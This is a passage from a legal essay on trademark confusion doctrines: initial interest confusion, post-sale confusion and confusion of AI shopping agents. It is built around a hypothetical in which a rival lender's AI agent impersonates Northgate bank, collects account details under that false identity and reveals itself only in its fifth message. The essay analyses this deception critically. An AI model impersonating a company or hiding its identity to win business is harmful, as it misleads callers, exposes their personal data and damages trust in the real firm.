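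The road sign analogy fits the Northgate agent much better than it fitted West Coast, because the agent tells the customer something false and she acts on it. By the time she learns the truth, she has already been diverted.

### Three kinds of harm

Pane (2024), in *Navigating the Algorithmic Marketplace*, quotes a useful list of the harms from *Australian Gold v. Hatfield* (2006), a Tenth Circuit case that also involved metatags:

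- **Diversion.** The customer turns to a seller whom she wrongly believes the trademark owner has authorised.
- **Influence on the later choice.** The mistaken impression that the two businesses may be associated can affect what she finally decides to buy.
- **Borrowed credibility.** She gives the seller's product a hearing it has not earned, because of the reputation behind the mark.

The last of these explains *Grotrian* and the oil trader case better than diversion does. In both cases the seller had to get a cautious buyer to listen, and the borrowed name helped. All three harms concern customers' choices in a market and the trademark owner's place in it. None includes what the customer herself may lose if she buys nothing.

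### Labels that come first

The Ninth Circuit later retreated from *Brookfield*. In *Network Automation v. Advanced Systems Concepts* (2011), a maker of job-scheduling software had bought a competitor's marks as search keywords for its advertisements. The court overturned an order against the advertiser. It told trial judges to consider how the advertisements were labelled and what else appeared on the screen, neither of which is among the eight *Sleekcraft* factors. It also observed that shoppers take more care as the internet loses its novelty.

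The majority in the Ninth Circuit's *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon.com* (2015) relied almost entirely on labels. Judge Barry Silverman reduced the dispute over Amazon's search results for watches to who the reasonable customer was and what she would reasonably believe from the screen. The watches cost several hundred dollars, so she would be prudent and used to shopping online. She would see ten results, each with a photograph and the names of the product and its maker. At least two were books, and none carried the MTM name. Silverman compared Amazon's page to a diner where a customer asks for a Coke and hears "No Coke. Pepsi."

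Judge Carlos Bea dissented. Two other online shops told people who searched for the watches that they had no matching results. Amazon repeated the brand's name above its list of results and never said it did not stock the brand. A shopper might suppose that Luminox, whose watches headed the list, had bought MTM, and might look at a Luminox for that reason. Bea thought a jury should decide. He also accused the majority of adding the words "at point of sale" to the statute.

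The two sides disagreed about how clear the labels were, but the labels were there from the start. The majority approved an earlier judge's remark that a shopper isn't confused if she knows, or should know, "from the outset" that a result is unrelated to the brand she typed. Northgate's callers can't know from the outset that they have reached a rival, because the rival's label arrives in the fifth message, after they have spent four talking to what they think is their bank.

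### Where the circuits stand

The broad division in the table below comes from Pane's list of courts that accept the doctrine and Rothman's 2005 survey in *Initial Interest Confusion*. *The Initial Interest Confusion Doctrine Refuses to Die*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, describes several of the recent limits.

| Federal circuit | Position on initial interest confusion |
|---|---|
| First | Has not adopted it, and has suggested that only confusion at the time of purchase counts |
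| Second | Accepts it, but requires intentional deception in internet cases |
| Third | Accepts it as one way to show confusion under the ordinary factors; intent is relevant but not essential |
| Fourth | Disavows it, and judges a web address together with the site it leads to |
| Fifth | Accepts it |
| Sixth | Accepts it, but said in 2020 that merely invoking the term is not enough |
| Seventh | Accepts it broadly, and gives special weight to customers' lack of care |
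| Eighth | Accepted it in 2021, except where customers are sophisticated and careful |
| Ninth | Accepts it, but clear labels can defeat it online |
| Tenth | Accepts it, on the basis of the three harms |
| Eleventh, District of Columbia and Federal | Undecided in Rothman's survey and absent from Pane's list |

Northgate's chances would depend on where it sued. In New York it would have to prove intentional deception, which would be easy against a lender that wrote the false greeting. That requirement would probably protect the developer of a general-purpose assistant that claimed, unprompted, to be Northgate and later corrected itself.

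In the Eighth Circuit, the rival would argue that people take care over loans, but care helps little when callers can question only the agent. In the Fourth Circuit, the rival would ask the judge to read all five messages together, as judges there read a web address together with its site. The comparison is weak because a visitor sees a site's disclaimer as soon as the page opens, while the caller hears four false messages before the true one.

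### Whether the doctrine adds anything

Rothman argued that courts were using "initial interest confusion" for two different situations. In one, a customer is mistaken about a product's source but learns the truth before she buys. In the other, a competitor catches her interest without ever confusing her. The Lanham Act forbids uses "likely to cause confusion", so Rothman thought that merely attracting interest could not infringe, and that the metatags in *Brookfield* had done only that.

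Rothman gives the example of a person who searches for "itunes" because it is the only music service they can name. That person may well want to see alternatives, and a rule that hid them would not help. Rothman also rejects the idea that profiting from another company's goodwill is wrong in itself. In 1938 the Supreme Court let Kellogg sell shredded wheat, although another company had created the market for it, because Kellogg deceived nobody about who made the cereal.

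But Rothman would not excuse sellers merely because they correct the lie before the sale. Suppose a Grotrian-Steinweg dealer advertises a sale on "the Original Steinways". A customer drives across town, discovers the truth in the shop and either buys the piano anyway or goes home without one. She has lost an afternoon and petrol money because of the lie, and Rothman thinks courts are right to treat that as infringement.

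She proposed replacing the doctrine with a narrower rule against "pre-sale confusion". The trademark owner would have to prove that reasonably prudent potential buyers were likely to make a real and more than trivial mistake. The owner would not have to prove that the defendant meant to deceive anyone, that the two businesses competed, or that the mistake changed what people bought. Mistyping the address of United Airlines and landing on untied.com, a site that criticises the airline, would be too trivial to count, because the visitor sees her error at once and can easily go back.

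Goldman would abolish the doctrine, and two recent cases show why. The software company Dassault spent years suing Childress, who taught people to use its CATIA design program and ran the website practicalcatia.com. In 2024 a jury found that confusion was likely. Childress argued that the finding could only have rested on initial interest confusion, which he said the Sixth Circuit had rejected earlier in the same case. In February 2026 the trial judge replied that the Sixth Circuit had criticised the doctrine without ruling it out.

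The Sixth Circuit had criticized Dassault for not explaining why any confusion from a search result would not be "instantly dissipated without any harm" once a person opened the site and saw that it was independent. In *How Does the Initial Interest Confusion Doctrine Improve Trademark Analyses?*, Goldman asks what the doctrine contributed to the case and finds nothing.

The other case concerned Vintage Brand, which sold merchandise bearing Penn State University's marks. A jury awarded the university $28,000, and Vintage Brand objected that the university had raised initial interest confusion at trial although it was not part of the university's legal theory. In October 2025 the judge answered that initial interest confusion was one way of showing confusion under the usual factors, not a separate claim. The evidence for it came from one witness, who had searched on Google and seen Vintage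 Brand's products beside licensed ones. Experts for both sides had also found confusion on Vintage Brand's own website, though the defence expert's net figures were much lower. Goldman, in *‘Initial Interest Confusion’ Is More of a Vibe Than a Credible Legal Doctrine*, points out that the judge could have written the same opinion without using the term.

He is right about both cases, but neither resembles Northgate's. Childress's disclaimers would have corrected any mistake as soon as a visitor arrived, and Vintage Brand's website never corrected the mistake. The Northgate agent's lie lasts long enough to affect what people do and stops just before they sign.

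On those facts, the ordinary factors would not settle the case. Northgate would win on similarity, intent and the relatedness of the services, but the rival could concede all three and argue that customers were no longer confused when they agreed to borrow. The factors help a judge decide whether people were mistaken, but not when the mistake has to exist. The best defence of the initial interest doctrine is that it resolves this question, because otherwise a seller could lie to every customer as long as it told them the truth before taking their money.

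Goldman could reply that this takes one sentence of statutory interpretation and no separate doctrine. The statute doesn't limit when confusion must occur, as Bea said, and even Rothman accepts that Congress's 1962 changes allow courts to consider confusion before a sale. That seems the better view. Northgate needs the rule about timing, and the name "initial interest confusion" has mostly caused trouble. Doellinger (2001) already called the doctrine "muddled and nearly incoherent", though he did not want courts to abandon it.

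The problem continued in 2025. In September an Illinois judge let a pet company proceed against a competitor that had used the words "fun feeder" in its Amazon listings for dog bowls. The judge followed older Seventh Circuit case law and thought initial interest confusion could defeat the defence that the words merely described the product. The same month a New York judge let a jury decide a claim against a former employee who had bought Google advertisements, under his old employer's name, for posts criticising it. Goldman objects that an angry former employee is not competing with the company for customers. Rothman's requirement that the mistake be real and more than trivial would help judges sort such cases better.

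### What the customer has lost by the fifth message

A judge would do better to consider what the customer did during the four messages than only how long they took. They may take two minutes, and a judge who looked only at the time might accept the rival's argument that this is no worse than mistyping a web address, and that anyone who dislikes the fifth message can hang up.

She has spent some time with the agent, and much of that effort may be hard to reuse. If she has explained her debts and answered questions about her income, she must either do it all again with the real Northgate or listen to the offer in front of her. Starting again becomes more trouble with each question the agent asks before it corrects itself. The Ninth Circuit described the same choice at Exit 7, where drivers who preferred West Coast might decide that looking further was not worth the trouble.

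A customer misled before a deal may lose personal data as well as time, and the data is harder to get back. A visitor to the wrong website will often notice the mistake before typing anything, but a support agent asks for details early, and the customer gives them because she believes the false name. In a dispute between two software companies, Keeper Security and Keeper Tax, a judge thought in November 2025 that customers might take little care at first and more once the product required sensitive information. The Northgate agent is still claiming to be the bank when it asks for an account number, so customers have no chance to look again before they answer.

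The Tenth Circuit's list of harms does not include exposure of personal data. Northgate could raise it indirectly by arguing that the data influenced the caller's choice, because a lender that knows her balance and current interest rate can quote her a slightly lower rate. But if she hangs up without borrowing, the bank has lost little and she has still given her details to a stranger.

The deception also damages trust, which is a loss for both of them. By the fifth message the agent has answered several questions as Northgate, perhaps very well, and some of the confidence it has earned will carry over to the rival's loan. Someone who feels cheated may instead doubt the next person who phones from Northgate, even when the call is genuine. The bank is then worse off although the rival has won no customer, because people can rely less on the Northgate name to know whom they are dealing with.

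Courts that accept the doctrine do not require a diverted sale. The Ninth Circuit said that using someone else's mark to capture a customer's attention may infringe even if no sale follows. So Northgate could win without showing that any customer switched, but it would win because its goodwill was misused. The callers' lost time and exposed data would matter mainly as evidence that the confusion was more than trivial, and a judge who applied the doctrine literally could ignore them.

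The rival's records might show how much it gained by delaying the disclosure. Suppose its software also tested a version of the agent that named the rival in the first message. If six in 100 callers borrowed after the early disclosure and ten in 100 after the late one, the false identity apparently won four extra loans per 100 calls. Comparing how many callers shared account details under each version would measure a loss that the sales figures leave out. A lender that had seen these results and kept the late disclosure would struggle to call it harmless.

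This assumes that the fifth message is clear. If it names the rival without denying a link to Northgate, some callers will think the bank has passed them to a partner, much as Bea's shopper might think Luminox had bought MTM. They would still be mistaken about affiliation when they signed, so Northgate could rely on confusion at the point of sale.

### Offering a rival's product openly

Suppose a customer asks a general shopping assistant for a Northgate loan, and it replies that it doesn't offer Northgate's loans but can show her one from another lender. She may take the other loan, and Northgate may lose a customer who asked for it by name, but she hasn't mistaken anyone's identity. This case is like the diner with no Coke, and it should not create trademark liability even if the assistant earns a commission.

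A harder case reached a judge in Georgia in November 2025. Tushnet's *Landing page that misdirected searchers away from real senior living community* explains that a referral service called Caring had a page about a care home outside its network. Buttons on the page invited families to request a tour, ask about costs or check for vacancies. Anyone who clicked reached a Caring representative, who recommended other homes that paid Caring a commission.

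The judge let the home's owner proceed with claims of false association and false advertising. Tushnet found some of the reasoning about affiliation worryingly broad, since the judge thought that merely having a page on Caring's site might suggest a connection. She found the argument about the buttons more persuasive, because they were labelled as providing information about the home and never did. She notes that the buttons would not have been false if they had worked as labelled.

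An AI assistant could do the representatives' job. A button labeled "Ask Northgate about rates" would give the assistant a false identity, so it could mislead a customer who clicked the button without ever saying "I am Northgate". If the button said "Compare Northgate with other lenders", the same assistant could recommend the same loan without deceiving anyone.

### Steering that the customer cannot see

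Pane wants courts to apply initial interest confusion if a seller exploits a well-known brand's name inside the system that chooses products, so that an assistant recommends the seller's product and the shopper never hears about the brand. Judges have excused clearly labelled search results partly because online shoppers are careful and can easily go elsewhere. Pane argues that this reasoning cannot extend to a voice assistant that suggests at most three products, or to a service that reorders groceries without asking.

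Pane is right that labels do less good there. The shopper in the *Multi Time Machine* case could read ten labels and compare them, but a person whose assistant has already chosen for her has nothing to compare. Pane's precedents are less convincing. The metatag cases support claims over marks that customers never see, but critics have attacked them more successfully than any other part of the doctrine. She also relies on a 2019 ruling that let the kitchenware retailer Williams-Sonoma proceed against Amazon, but customers in that case could see the advertisement telling them to buy "Williams & Sonoma" on Amazon.

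The larger problem is that hidden steering doesn't always confuse people about a product's source. In one of Pane's examples, an algorithm recommends a competitor's product as an alternative to a famous brand, and the shopper buys the famous brand anyway. Pane thinks the diversion could still confuse the shopper about how the two brands are related. But people often want alternatives, as Rothman's iTunes example shows, and by Pane's reasoning almost any recommendation of an alternative could lead to a lawsuit.

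Her proposal works better against sellers who give the system a false identity. Although Rothman criticizes *Brookfield*, she would allow a claim on the facts of *Niton v. Radiation Monitoring Devices* (1998). Radiation Monitoring had copied Niton's metatags so thoroughly that the hidden code on its own site identified the site as the "Home Page of Niton Corporation". A lender that labels its website as Northgate's so that shopping assistants will recommend it is doing the same thing, and customers who follow the recommendation will arrive mistaken about whose site it is. When the assistant itself makes the purchase, there may be no person who holds that mistaken belief, so Pane would also amend the Act to cover machines.

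If an assistant claims to give independent advice but favours whoever pays it, the customer has a different complaint. She knows who made the product but not why the assistant chose it. The families who used Caring's website had a similar complaint, and the judge in Georgia allowed a false advertising claim that did not depend on anyone confusing one care home with another.

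## Post-sale confusion: third parties who meet the imitation later

Some people hear the Northgate agent only in a shared clip that ends before the disclosure. They did not call anyone and may not want a loan. Initial interest confusion does not help Northgate here, because nothing drew these listeners towards a purchase. Courts have dealt with such people under the doctrine of post-sale confusion, which developed around things that owners show to others, such as a clock on a wall, a car in the street or a handbag.

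### Buyers who knew the truth

The usual starting point is the Second Circuit's *Mastercrafters Clock & Radio Co. v. Vacheron & Constantin-Le Coultre Watches* (1955). The Atmos was a Swiss clock powered by changes in the atmosphere that sold for at least $175. In 1952 Mastercrafters brought out an electric clock that looked the same but had a cord, carried Mastercrafters' name, and cost $30 or $40. The trial judge saw nothing unlawful in a plainly marked copy.

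The appeal court reversed him. Judge Jerome Frank reasoned that some customers would buy the cheap clock for prestige, because their visitors would take it for an expensive one. A visitor probably wouldn't notice the name or the cord, and her likely mistake was enough, even though no visitor gave evidence. Frank also reasoned that because Mastercrafters had intended to profit from the Atmos's reputation, it had to prove that confusion was unlikely, and it had not done so.

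In *Ferrari S.P.A. Esercizio v. Roberts* (1991), the Sixth Circuit applied the doctrine to cars. Carl Roberts sold fibreglass shells that made a Chevrolet Corvette or a Pontiac Fiero look like a Ferrari. A kit cost about $8,500, while the Daytona Spyder it copied sold for one to two million dollars, and Ferrari had built only 100. Roberts's customers understood that they were not buying Ferraris, because he told them so. The court still upheld an order that stopped him from making the cars. In his opinion for the court, Judge Ryan relied on Congress's removal of the word "purchasers" from the Act, and on a survey in which 68 per cent of people could not tell a photograph of a similar replica from one of the real car. The researchers had removed the badges from both cars, so the survey showed little about how people would judge a labelled replica.

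Judge Cornelia Kennedy dissented. She would have asked only whether potential buyers were confused, and would have remedied any confusion with a label. She pointed out that Roberts would violate the majority's order even if he wrote on the doors and hood, in block letters, that Ferrari had nothing to do with the car.

In *Hermès International v. Lederer de Paris Fifth Avenue* (2000), two New York shops sold copies of Hermès handbags, some for as much as $27,000. They told customers that the bags were copies but that nobody else would be able to tell. The trial judge thought that Hermès had waited too long to sue and that the sales did the public no harm. Judge Michael Telesca, writing for the Second Circuit, rejected both points. He held that deliberate infringers can't use delay as a defence against an injunction, and that the public that trademark law protects includes people who took the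 copies for real bags.

### Why an onlooker's mistake might matter

An onlooker buys nothing, so these courts had to explain who is harmed by her mistake. Their most common answer is that the genuine product loses prestige. The owner of a real Hermès bag has paid partly for its scarcity, and Telesca reasoned that widespread copies reduce that scarcity. He also counted it as a harm when a buyer passes off a copy as genuine and gains the status of an owner at a "knockoff price".

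The Ferrari court also reasoned that people who see a cheap-looking or rusty replica may blame Ferrari for the poor quality and think less of the company. It borrowed the point from a 1986 case about $25 counterfeit Rolex watches, in which a judge imagined someone examining a fake, believing it was real, and deciding that Rolex watches weren't worth the money.

The Hermès court was also concerned about later buyers. A copy that its first owner bought knowingly may turn up in the second-hand market, where only an expert could tell it from an original. Shoppers who know this may avoid the originals too. This is the least controversial of the three harms, since someone eventually buys a copy believing it is genuine.

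### Raustiala and Sprigman's objections

Raustiala and Sprigman (2018), in *Rethinking Post-Sale Confusion*, accept that such harms occur but think they are rare and that courts assume them far too readily. Their main example is adidas's lawsuit against Payless, a discount chain that sold trainers resembling a well-known adidas model but with four stripes instead of three. Adidas conceded that nobody was likely to be confused at the till. An Oregon jury still awarded it more than $300 million, which the court later cut to $65 million.

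They argue that a passer-by will be confused only if she notices the shoes, which most people won't. She must also know adidas well enough to recognise its design but not well enough to spot the extra stripe, and be standing at a distance where she can see the resemblance but not the differences. They then estimate how many passers-by might be buyers. They suppose that of every 1,000 people on a New York street, 100 own adidas shoes and ten of those plan to buy another pair, while another 50 are considering their first. Only a few of these 60 potential customers will look at a stranger's feet.

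To blame the brand for poor quality, an onlooker must also see that the stitching is bad without realising that the shoe is a fake. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in 2018 in another adidas case, against Skechers.

Their objection to the prestige theory is that the harm doesn't depend on confusion. Copies can make a design too common for fashionable buyers even if everybody knows which ones are copies. They are also uneasy about a law that protects people's ability to display their social class. A person who receives a Hermès bag free at an awards ceremony gets the same status for even less than a copy costs, and nobody thinks she has infringed anything. Confusion may even help the brand, because an onlooker who admires the copy may buy the original. They cite a doctoral study in which over 40 per cent of buyers of counterfeit handbags later bought the real brand.

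They would therefore make the plaintiff prove that a meaningful number of potential buyers were likely to be confused and that the confusion was likely to do harm. A trademark owner can reply that the Lanham Act requires neither, because it forbids uses that are likely to confuse, and Congress deleted the word "purchasers", which had tied the confusion to a purchase. But the House committee said in 1962 that it was removing the word because the provision covered potential as well as actual purchasers, which supports a narrower reading. The Seventh Circuit limits the doctrine to potential purchasers, and the First Circuit does not.

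Sheff (2011) argues in *Veblen Brands* for abandoning the doctrine. He thinks liability for confusing bystanders is sound in theory but rests on speculation in practice. The Sixth Circuit has become more cautious about the doctrine but has not abandoned it. In 2005, it refused to let Gibson use the doctrine against a rival maker whose guitar resembled the Les Paul (Gelman, 2005). A year later, in *General Motors Corp. v. Keystone Automotive Industries* (2006), it revived a claim over copied emblems on replacement car grilles because the parties disputed whether anyone could see the emblems.

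That last question is a sensible place to start with any onlooker, and the leading British case turned on a version of it.

### Football boots seen from above

Iconix owns the Umbro sportswear brand, whose logos have appeared on football boots in Britain since 1987. In 2018, Dream Pairs began selling footwear there through Amazon and eBay, with a logo that Iconix considered too similar to Umbro's. The UK Supreme Court's summary of *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL v Dream Pairs Europe Inc* (2025) gives the findings of the three courts that heard the case.

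| Court | Similarity of the logos | Likely confusion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Court, 2023 | Very low | None | Dream Pairs |
| Court of Appeal, 2024 | Moderately high after sale, especially on a boot seen from above | Yes, for a significant proportion of consumers | Iconix |
| Supreme Court, 2025 | High Court's finding restored | High Court's finding restored | Dream Pairs |

The trial judge, Mr Justice Miles, thought the Amazon listings and labels made it "abundantly clear" that Dream Pairs was a separate brand, according to the law firm CMS's *Supreme Court delivers key ruling on post-sale confusion in trade mark infringement*. The Court of Appeal objected that people in the street don't see a listing, but look down at the logo on somebody else's feet, where its shape looks different.

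Dream Pairs argued before the UK Supreme Court that confusion after a sale should count only if it affects a later purchase. The justices unanimously rejected this. They found no support for it in the European cases, the directives behind the British statute or the international agreement on trademarks, and no reason of principle to adopt it. A mark still indicates origin after the goods are sold, so confusion at that stage can be enough for infringement, even if nobody was confused at the sale and nobody buys anything afterwards. Raustiala and Sprigman want American courts to adopt almost exactly the requirement that the justices rejected.

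The court allowed judges to consider how people see a sign after the sale, but only in circumstances that are "realistic and representative". For footwear, that includes seeing shoes on another person's feet from head height. The average consumer in this case represented the adult population of the United Kingdom and did not have to be a buyer of Dream Pairs' products.

Iconix won these arguments but lost the case. Miles had considered the different angles and the position after the sale, and was not persuaded. The justices said that reasonable judges could differ on such a question, and that an appeal court may not replace a trial judge's assessment just because it would have reached a different one. Post-sale confusion is therefore an established basis for a claim in Britain, but a trademark owner who fails to persuade the trial judge may be unable to overturn the decision on appeal.

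### When the product is a recording

A phone call normally leaves nothing for an onlooker to see, which is one reason the leading cases concern goods. But the caller who saved a recording of the Northgate conversation can play it to other people, much as the owner of the clock could hang it where visitors would see it.

Several of Raustiala and Sprigman's doubts are much weaker for such a clip. The passer-by in New York had to notice a stranger's shoes in a crowd, but a person who presses play is already paying attention. Customers may also send the clip to people who share their bank, so a larger share of listeners would be making decisions about Northgate than the share of passers-by making decisions about adidas. Their point that a poor copy fools people only from far enough away also matters less, because a good voice clone may have no flaw, like the fourth stripe on the shoes, that a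 closer listener could notice.

Their paradox about quality also disappears with voice clones. Bad stitching on a shoe lowers an onlooker's opinion of the brand, but it is also a clue that the shoe is fake. A voice clone can give terrible advice in a flawless imitation. Suppose the agent, still posing as Northgate, tells an elderly caller to borrow against her house to pay for a holiday. A listener would blame the bank, and nothing in the voice would suggest that the advice came from anyone else. Northgate's best argument about harm is that people who hear the clip will move their savings elsewhere.

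Prestige matters little to a bank, but it could matter to celebrities. A fan might pay for an AI-made birthday greeting from a film star, knowing that it is synthetic, and then show it to friends who believe the star recorded it. She has bought her friends' admiration, just as Mastercrafters' customers bought their visitors'. If such greetings become common, a real one will impress people less. Raustiala and Sprigman would answer that the real greeting loses its value because imitations are everywhere, whether or not anyone is fooled. That seems right for people who want something rare, but it is less convincing for the friends, who may think the star endorses whatever they heard her say.

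### How often people are fooled

Experiments give some idea of how many people would believe such material. Hany Farid, Getty's expert in its case against Stability AI, tested voice clones with two colleagues in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). In one task, people heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one was a real voice and the other its clone, they said it was the same person about 80 per cent of the time. In another task, they heard a single recording and judged whether it was real. They identified AI voices as AI only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

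Results for video are no better. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was about 57 per cent for video and 62 per cent for audio. Overall accuracy was about 56 per cent, not significantly better than chance. Those papers tested older generators than today's, so they probably understate the problem.

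The participants also had an advantage over someone who receives a clip from her brother, because they knew that some of the material was fake and that their task was to find it. But she may know the voice. Northgate's customers have heard the spokeswoman for years and might notice a wrong intonation that a stranger would miss, though familiarity could equally make them trust the voice sooner.

None of these figures measures trademark confusion. Someone who doesn't notice that a voice is synthetic has not necessarily decided whose it is, and someone who does notice may still think Northgate built the assistant. The 80 per cent result comes closest because the question was about identity. Northgate would still need a survey that used the actual clip and asked people who was behind it before mentioning AI.

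### What takes the place of the sale

In the older cases, the sale took the product out of the seller's control and gave it to a buyer who knew it was an imitation and would show it to people who didn't. For generated content, the equivalent moment is when the maker first hands it over or publishes it, whether or not anyone pays. The rival's agent releases its words to each caller as it speaks, and a video service releases a clip when the user downloads it.

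A sale also shows that the defendant was in business, but releasing a clip does not. After *Iconix*, the onlooker need not be near a transaction, but the defendant must still have used the sign in trade, in both Britain and the United States. The rival lender easily meets this requirement because its agent was promoting loans even to callers who declined them. A teenager who makes a fake Northgate announcement to amuse his friends probably does not meet it, however many people believe the announcement.

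The same requirement usually protects people who pass a clip on. A customer who forwards the recording to warn her sister about Northgate's terrible advice is spreading a falsehood, but she isn't trading. Northgate can therefore bring a trademark claim only against the maker, if against anyone, so it matters how much responsibility the maker should bear for what happens to the clip later.

### Choosing representative conditions

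Bystanders see shoes in a predictable way, looking down at them on someone's feet, and a judge can put on a pair and check. A clip may reach one viewer full-screen with its caption intact, another on a phone with the sound off, and a third as an eight-second excerpt in someone else's video, perhaps one explaining that the clip is fake. All of these viewing conditions are realistic, but it is much harder to say which is representative.

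A court could choose which version to judge by counting views. Suppose that a Northgate clip had two million views, and the platforms' records show that 1.5 million were of a copy that ended before the correction, 300,000 were of the full recording, and 200,000 were of posts exposing the fake. The court would then naturally judge the shortened copy. The English judge in the Getty case likewise gave most weight to what real users were likely to see. However, private messaging services may have no viewing records to count.

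Another problem with counting is that the maker's liability would depend on what strangers did, and could change from week to week as a new version spread. It is probably better to choose the viewing conditions that a sensible maker would have expected at release, and to use the later figures as evidence of that expectation. Anyone who releases a short, startling video of a banker should expect people to watch it on phones, without the caption, and to share the startling part. The maker of an hour-long training film has less reason to expect a stranger to take three seconds of it and replace the soundtrack.

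### Labels that come off

Suppose a company that sells fraud-awareness courses makes a video in which a clone of Northgate's spokeswoman asks customers to confirm their passwords. The words "AI-generated training example" appear along the bottom, and everyone on the course knows that's what the video is. Then one student crops out the label and posts the video, and thousands of people think the bank is asking for their passwords.

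Courts have already refused to excuse sellers whose labels or notices are seen only at the point of sale. In *Lois Sportswear v. Levi Strauss* (1986, edited text from MIT OpenCourseWare), the seller's labels prevented most confusion when people bought its jeans. The trial court still found likely confusion, because people who saw the jeans later saw only a stitching pattern much like Levi's. In *Arsenal v Reed* (2002), a trader sold Arsenal football scarves from a stall with a notice saying that they were unofficial. The European court observed that people who came across the scarves away from the stall would not see the notice. *Whose Shoes Are You Wearing?* (Hulstein and Linsner, 2025) explains that the UK Supreme Court endorsed the line of cases that began with *Arsenal*. CMS asks whether disclaimers will still work in Britain once the goods have left the shop.

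But the labels on the jeans and scarves disappeared through ordinary use, which the sellers could foresee, whereas the student turned an honest video into a deceptive one. Sheff similarly argues that holding the original maker liable when a later seller passes off copies as genuine conflicts with the Supreme Court's long-standing rules on contributory infringement. The training company would probably escape liability under the *Inwood* test, because it neither encouraged the student nor knew what he was planning.

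A fair test would be whether the label could survive the sharing that the maker had reason to expect. A disclosure in the caption is lost when somebody downloads the video, and one spoken in the last seconds is lost when somebody trims it. A maker who relies on either is like the trader with the notice on his stall, even if a statute required the label and the maker complied. The training company's strip is a borderline case, since many apps automatically crop a video to fit the screen. If the company had put the words across the middle of the picture, it should not be liable for a student who painted them out.

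Intent to fool third parties should override this in favour of liability. The shops in the Hermès case were truthful with their customers, and lost partly because they promised that nobody else would know. A video service that advertises greetings your friends will never recognise as fake makes the same promise. A label that its customers can remove with one click should not protect it from liability.

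The rival lender attached no label that someone could remove. Its agent made four false statements and corrected them in its fifth message, so a caller who shares only those four statements has not changed their meaning. She has passed on what the lender chose to have its agent say, in a form the lender could easily have predicted.

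## When the deceived party is a machine

Some of Northgate's customers send AI agents to ask about loan rates, so they never hear the false greeting themselves. When the rival lender's program identifies itself as Northgate's assistant, the customer's program proceeds as if that were true. No person has seen or heard the bank's name, so it isn't obvious that anyone is confused.

IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion* argues that nobody is deceived when a chatbot chooses the product. In its example, a shopper asks for the best headphones under $300, and Claude or ChatGPT picks a pair, often before she has seen a list. The article says that software only reads reviews, complaints and returns, and "does not mistake one running shoe for another". It sums up the argument as "No human, no confusion", and without confusion the brand has no case.

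Pane also thinks software has taken over much of the choosing, but she would amend the Lanham Act to reflect this, so that a "consumer" can be "human or machine".

In *Agentic AI*, the law firm Bird & Bird sees less need for change. If someone tells an agent to buy a named brand and a lookalike arrives, the firm thinks the average consumer is probably still the person who typed the instruction. That person may not be confused until the parcel comes, but in Britain this need not defeat the claim, because the Supreme Court accepted post-sale confusion in *Iconix*. The firm wonders whether the usual description of the average consumer, as reasonably well informed and observant, still fits someone who has a program do the looking.

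De Amstalden and Schafer suggest that trademark law may now have a second audience of machines, "or rather their developers". The two audiences make different mistakes. A customer who asks for Lush bath bombs knows that Lush is a company, but a system trained on everyday English may read "lush" as an adjective and search for something luxurious. Conversely, a program that compares product codes won't detect that a cheap cream comes in a famous brand's shade of blue.

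IPWatchdog's slogan depends both on how one reads the statute and on how software behaves, and it is open to doubt on each.

### Who has to be mistaken

Section 43(a)(1)(A) applies to a false representation that is "likely to cause confusion, or to cause mistake, or to deceive". The clause doesn't specify who must be confused, mistaken or deceived. That party could be a buyer or a passer-by, and the wording doesn't expressly exclude a program.

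The clause does specify what the mistake must be about. It can be about the "affiliation, connection, or association of such person with another person", where "such person" is the defendant and "another person" is whoever the defendant falsely claims a link with. In the Northgate example, the defendant is the rival lender and the other person is the bank. The clause also covers mistakes about the approval of the defendant's goods "by another person", here the bank or perhaps its spokeswoman.

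The grammar of the Act doesn't support Pane's reading of "another person" as the party who is deceived. If the phrase meant the customer, the Act would forbid the rival from confusing people about whether it was affiliated with its own customer, and no one makes that mistake.

Section 32 named the deceived party when Congress passed it in 1946, because it covered only uses likely to mislead "purchasers" about the source of the goods or services. In 1962 Congress struck out that limit, along with the similar phrase in the definition of "colorable imitation". The mistake no longer had to be a purchaser's or concern where the goods came from, so a mistake about sponsorship could also count. Section 43(a) contained no such phrase, and Congress rewrote it separately in 1988.

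The 1962 change helped protect onlookers in the dispute over replica Ferraris, but for machines it only removes an obstacle, since nobody at the time was planning for software that borrows money.

A judge would therefore have to rely on ordinary meaning. "Confusion" suggests a state of mind, and a court may well say that a program has none. "Mistake" is easier to apply to software, since people say that a vending machine has made a mistake when it accepts a foreign coin, without meaning that it has beliefs about money. But judges built the confusion test around the ordinary buyer, and most would hesitate to find infringement when only software had erred.

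### Pane's amendment

Pane wants Congress to settle the point. She would define "consumer" as any individual or entity, "human or machine", that acts on commercial information when buying something. Her definition of "machine", adapted from the European Union's AI Act, covers technology that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce recommendations or decisions. She would also extend "use in commerce" to marks that sellers integrate into digital interfaces. That would help against a lender that puts Northgate's name in code that only shopping assistants read.

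She then adds "machine" to section 43(a) in two places. The first addition makes "Any person, or machine" liable for a false representation. A shopping program has no money, so a trademark owner would gain nothing by suing it. The change could even do harm, since a developer might argue that the machine, not the company, used the mark.

The second addition is the one that should mainly extend the Act to deceived machines, but it is in the wrong place. Pane attaches "machine acting upon commercial information" to the words about approval "by another person", so it describes who has supposedly approved the goods. Read literally, the amended Act would stop a seller from falsely claiming that a shopping assistant had recommended its headphones. That is a reasonable rule, though the Act probably covers the case already, because a false claim that ChatGPT approved a product implies that OpenAI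 did. But this wording would not cover a customer's agent that mistook the rival for Northgate.

Her definition of "consumer" does not fill the gap, because neither section's confusion clause contains the word. Judges use it when they explain the test, so a definition might influence them, but it would not change the words they have to apply.

The drafting is easy to repair. Congress could give "deceive" an object, so that the clause covered deceiving "any person, or any automated system acting for a person". The phrase "acting for a person" matters because Pane's definition of a machine is wide enough to include a search engine's ranking system. A competitor who writes an honest comparative advertising page called "Alternatives to Northgate" hopes to influence that system. An amendment should cover false identities that mislead a customer's own agent, but not ordinary efforts to rank well.

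### Whether software makes this kind of mistake

In 2025, researchers published several tests of whether software can be fooled about who made or sells something, and software failed many of them. The IPWatchdog article claims that machines can't be fooled this way, which would make an amendment pointless, but it cites no tests.

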